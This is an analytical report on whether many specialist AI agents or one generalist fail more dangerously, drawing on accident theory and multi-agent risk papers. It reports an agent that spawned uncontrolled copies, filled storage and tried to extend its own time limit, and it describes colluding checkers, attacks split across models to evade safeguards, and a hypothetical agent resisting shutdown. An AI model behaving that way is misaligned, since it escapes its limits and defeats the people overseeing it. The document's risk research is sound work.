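Suppose the ten generalists that each fail on 1% of days have failures with a correlation of 0.26, the figure Gorbett and colleagues found between model families. If a shared flaw causes this correlation by stopping all ten at once, they lose all their output on about 0.26% of days, or roughly once a year. The ten required specialists lose everything on 0.996% of days, or nearly four times a year. Total loss is therefore about four times less frequent with the generalists, whereas it would be about 10^18 times less frequent if their failures were independent.

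This is close to the worst case for that correlation, because all ten cannot fail together more often than any two of them do. If the correlation came from many small flaws that each affected a few generalists, all ten would fail together much less often. The figure also comes from judgements about individual claims, and no one has shown that failures lasting a whole day have the same correlation.

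Specialists trained on different data might make more varied mistakes. Goel and colleagues compared a Falcon model with a Llama model of similar size before and after each developer trained its model to follow instructions. The models' similarity rose from 0.04 to 0.17, and they suggest that similar training examples may be the reason. Training on different examples might have the opposite effect, but they did not test this. But many specialists start from the same few general models and may keep those models' flaws.

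The closest available comparison gives little reason to expect separate failures. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with two cheaper, faster "decision models" at judging text against set criteria. The two kinds of judge made correlated errors, and the language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors. Two decision models are too few to support conclusions about specialists in general.

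Even if specialists make more varied mistakes, that variety helps only if one specialist can check or replace another. A medical model and a legal model may share no flaws, but neither can do the other's work.

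## What accident theorists and AI risk analysts conclude

Experts have argued for more than 40 years about whether complicated, closely linked systems must eventually fail badly. The strength of their conclusions depends on the cases they use, which range from nuclear accidents to invented scenarios about AI.

### Normal accidents

In *Normal Accidents* (Perrow, 1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow developed a theory that began with the Three Mile Island nuclear accident. He classified systems by how tightly coupled they are and by their *interactive complexity*, or how much their parts can affect one another in ways nobody planned or can easily see. He argued that when a system is both complex and tightly coupled, small faults will eventually combine into an accident that operators cannot understand in time to stop.

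Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they come from the nature of the system, though he considered them uncommon or even rare. The theory therefore supports half of the robust-yet-fragile tradeoff, because it predicts rare, serious failures but doesn't predict that everyday failures will become less common. Perrow also argued that safeguards can backfire by adding complexity. At Chernobyl, for example, a test of a new safety system helped cause the meltdown.

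Perrow drew on case studies and classified whole industries rather than particular designs. He acknowledged that he might have judged an industry's complexity and coupling partly by how often it had accidents, which would make the argument circular. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, point out that his categories also predict accident rates poorly. Aircraft are in his riskiest category, yet commercial flights rarely crash. He ranks mining as fairly low risk, but it has historically been very dangerous.

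Leveson and colleagues also cite nuclear weapons, none of which had detonated by accident in more than 60 years. This record is weaker evidence against Perrow, because if accidental detonations happened once every 50 years on average, there would be a 30% chance of seeing none in 60.

### The reply from aircraft carriers

*The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) challenged the view that most such organizations will eventually fail spectacularly. The paper examined flight operations on US aircraft carriers, and related research covered air traffic control and a nuclear power plant. All three had long records of safe operation despite serious hazards.

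Aircraft carriers depend heavily on specialization. Rochlin and colleagues found that flight operations were so complex that nobody, on or off the ship, could know every task. The crew divided the work among smaller, more uniform units. Researchers in this school attribute the safety of such organizations mainly to how people work. *High reliability organizations* (2019) lists practices such as independent channels of communication, authority for the people closest to a danger, continuous training and learning from near misses.

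However, these researchers chose organizations for their good records, so the studies cannot show how often others with the same practices failed. *Organizing for Reliability* adds that the original studies looked at units that may not represent the larger organizations they belonged to.

Leveson and colleagues make the more basic objection that aircraft carriers and air traffic control are not tightly coupled. Controllers divide the airspace into sectors, limit the hand-offs between them and keep aircraft far enough apart to correct mistakes. Carriers can usually delay or divert planes in peacetime. The US ground stop of November 2026 fits this account, since every airborne plane landed safely despite the network faults.

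Leveson and colleagues conclude that accidents are not inevitable in any industry, because engineers can usually choose how tightly to couple a system. Engineers often choose tighter coupling because it tends to be more efficient.

### How each school might judge a chain of AI specialists

Both schools developed their ideas long before today's AI agents, but their criteria are easy to apply. Suppose a company uses one agent to plan software, another to write it, a third to test it and a fourth to install it, with no pause between steps.

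The plan shows a simple chain, but Perrow would look for connections it omits, such as a shared model, memory or cloud provider. If he found any, he would expect a serious accident eventually and doubt that another checking agent would prevent it.

A high-reliability researcher would ask how the company runs the chain, including whether the testing agent can stop an installation and whether anyone studies errors that happened to do no harm. A high-reliability organization would treat the unrepaired errors in *MASIF*'s successful runs as warnings.

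This approach depends on people who understand the work. The Gradient Institute's *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* warns that supervisors may trust agents too much because the agents usually perform well, and may lose the skills needed to step in. Fewer everyday failures could therefore make people less prepared for a rare one. This could also happen with a single reliable generalist.

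### The case for narrow services

In his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*, K. Eric Drexler argued that superintelligent abilities are more likely to come from many coordinated services, each limited to a task, than from a single agent. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) builds on this model.

The safety argument for narrow services is that people can inspect, replace and contain them more easily than a general agent. For example, a company can test an invoice-reading service on thousands of invoices with known answers, replace it without retraining anything else, and deny it access to the bank account. This argument is based on engineering practice rather than a measured comparison of accident rates.

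It is also weaker when the "service" is a general model with narrow instructions, as in many agent teams. The model still has its other abilities, so the company has to contain it by restricting its permissions. It could restrict a single general agent the same way, although an agent that both reads and pays invoices needs broader access than one that only reads them.

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, object that a group of AI systems can have dangerous abilities that none of its members has. Someone could split a cyberattack into harmless-looking steps and give each to a different model, so that no model's safeguards detect the attack. They also object that services meant to check one another might collude. Drexler has argued that designers can prevent collusion by restricting communication and by giving systems different training data and objectives.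 Hammond and colleagues reply that very few studies have tested whether such safety schemes withstand collusion.

### The case that interaction is the danger

Hammond and colleagues divide failures into three kinds: agents with the same goal that fail to coordinate, agents with different goals that come into conflict, and agents that collude when they should compete. The Gradient Institute lists six ways in which a team owned by one organization can fail:

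- An error by one agent spreads through the team.
- Agents misunderstand one another.
- Agents built on similar models share a weakness.
- Agents reinforce one another's mistakes by agreeing too readily.
- Agents misjudge what others know or will do.
- Agents pursue their own targets at the organization's expense.

Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, identify 17 risks, including the risk that individually safe agents form an unsafe system. Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind suggest that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task people routinely do, could first appear as a "patchwork" network of narrower agents.

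These works mix real events with experiments and invented examples.

| Source | Real events | Laboratory evidence | Invented scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hammond and colleagues | The 2010 stock market "flash crash" | Tests of driving decisions and rewritten news | Harmful goals emerging from many simple systems |
| *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* | One research agent's unintended actions during testing | Studies by other researchers | An example for each of the six failures |
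| Darius and colleagues | Harm from automated welfare decisions | Studies by other researchers | An AI-run power grid and a network of welfare agents |
| Tomašev and colleagues | None of patchwork AGI | Studies by other researchers | A network that gradually or suddenly becomes generally capable |

The clearest real case of a rare, very large loss is the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in value in 15 minutes. Later studies concluded that high-speed trading programs contributed to the crash but did not cause it. These programs were not modern AI agents, and they competed with one another instead of dividing up a task.

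In a driving experiment, Hammond and colleagues trained one model on the US convention of moving right for emergency vehicles and another on an Indian convention of moving left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for untrained versions. This shows that specialization can make everyday failures more common, but the researchers deliberately chose conflicting conventions.

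In another of their experiments, a model repeatedly rewrote 100 news articles in different styles. The share of factual questions it could answer correctly from the text fell from about 96% to below 60% by the eighth rewrite. The damage was gradual rather than rare and sudden. Losing about 6% of the remaining correct answers at each rewrite would produce a fall of this size.

Hammond and colleagues also describe an experiment by other researchers that comes closer to a sudden, large failure. A single malicious image spread harmful instructions through a simulated network of up to a million agents. The number of steps this took grew only logarithmically with the network's size. If the number of affected agents doubled at each step, the instructions would reach a million agents in about 20 steps.

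In the Gradient Institute's invented supply-chain scenario, a forecasting agent misreads 10,500 units as 105,000, and other agents then order materials, reschedule the factory and book trucks for ten times the real demand. In mid-2025 the institute knew of no spectacular public failure of a deployed agent team, but expected one soon. Its most detailed account of real misbehaviour concerns a single agent built to do scientific research, which started uncontrolled copies of a program, filled nearly a terabyte of storage and tried to extend its own time limit.

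Darius and colleagues base their welfare scenario on real systems, including SyRI, which the Dutch government used to look for welfare fraud only in poor neighbourhoods. In the scenario, one agency's AI agent wrongly labels a citizen high-risk, and other agencies' agents treat the label as confirmation of their own suspicions. The real systems harmed people, but they were not networks of AI agents. The imagined harm also builds up slowly, so the scenario does not show that losses would have a heavy tail.

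Tomašev and colleagues give one example of a patchwork ability as a team that writes a financial report, with separate agents to find documents, extract figures and analyse them. Kim and colleagues' experiments partly support the idea, since teams did much better than one agent in financial analysis but not in general. Tomašev and colleagues also cited single agents' difficulty with long software tasks, which has since eased considerably.

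Agreement among these four works is weaker evidence than it seems, because they are not independent. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* is cited by the other three, and two of its 44 authors are among the five who wrote *Distributional AGI Safety*. It also excludes risks that a single system would pose in much the same way and almost entirely leaves out the benefits of linking agents, so it cannot show whether linked systems are more dangerous than one general system.

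### Whether testing the parts is enough

Drexler's argument depends on people being able to verify services, and narrow tasks make testing easier. Analysts who emphasize interaction reply that a system made of safe parts can still be unsafe. Darius and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers could not predict the behaviour of a group of models by combining their individual results. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) also identifies a gap between checking each agent and assuring the safety of the whole system.

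The size of this gap depends on which agents can communicate. Ten services have 45 possible pairs and 1,013 groups of two or more, but there are just nine direct links to test if each service can pass work only to the next. Limiting hand-offs between air traffic controllers has a similar advantage. Testing each link separately could still miss errors that build up along the chain.

### What looser dependence would cost

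Tomašev and colleagues propose barriers between groups of agents, human approval for actions that affect the outside world, and automatic pauses when activity becomes abnormal. They acknowledge that agents are useful because they can act in the world, so every restriction makes them less useful. If safety checks make agents slower and more expensive, customers may choose less careful competitors. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) suggests that the right balance may vary by sector, with higher-risk sectors testing agents in sealed environments first.

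In the supply-chain scenario, the company could require human approval for any order more than twice the usual size. That would stop the mistaken order with little disruption on ordinary days, but it would also delay the response to a real surge in demand.

Human approval takes a lot of staff time when there are many actions to review. If a team of agents takes 10,000 actions a day and each review takes five minutes, reviewing the riskiest 1% would take about eight hours a day, roughly one person's work. Reviewing 10% would take about ten people. Reviewing just 1% works only if the company can tell which actions are risky.

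Cutting communication can also cause failures. Darius and colleagues describe simulated agents that could not communicate and kept blocking each other in a narrow passage. Risk-averse designs sacrifice little performance in the forest model, but nobody has measured the equivalent loss for a working team of AI agents.

### One capable system or many linked ones

None of these analysts estimates whether catastrophe is more likely to come from one capable system or from many linked ones. Tomašev and colleagues write that the developer of a single general system could in principle test it before release, whereas people might not notice that a network had become generally capable. But they also suggest that a network could be easier to govern, because regulators can observe and restrict exchanges between agents more easily than one model's internal reasoning.

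Leveson and colleagues criticize Perrow by arguing that comparing risks makes sense only for similar hazards. Their criticism also applies here, because a general agent that deliberately resists shutdown and a network that spreads a mistaken order are different hazards, and a design that reduces one may increase the other.

The choice may also be less clear-cut than it sounds. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* points out that even a single general system would work alongside less capable agents, people and institutions. Hammond and colleagues note that developers can spread the cost of training an advanced model over millions of copies. If those copies worked together, they would face both the risk of a shared flaw and the risk of a cascade.
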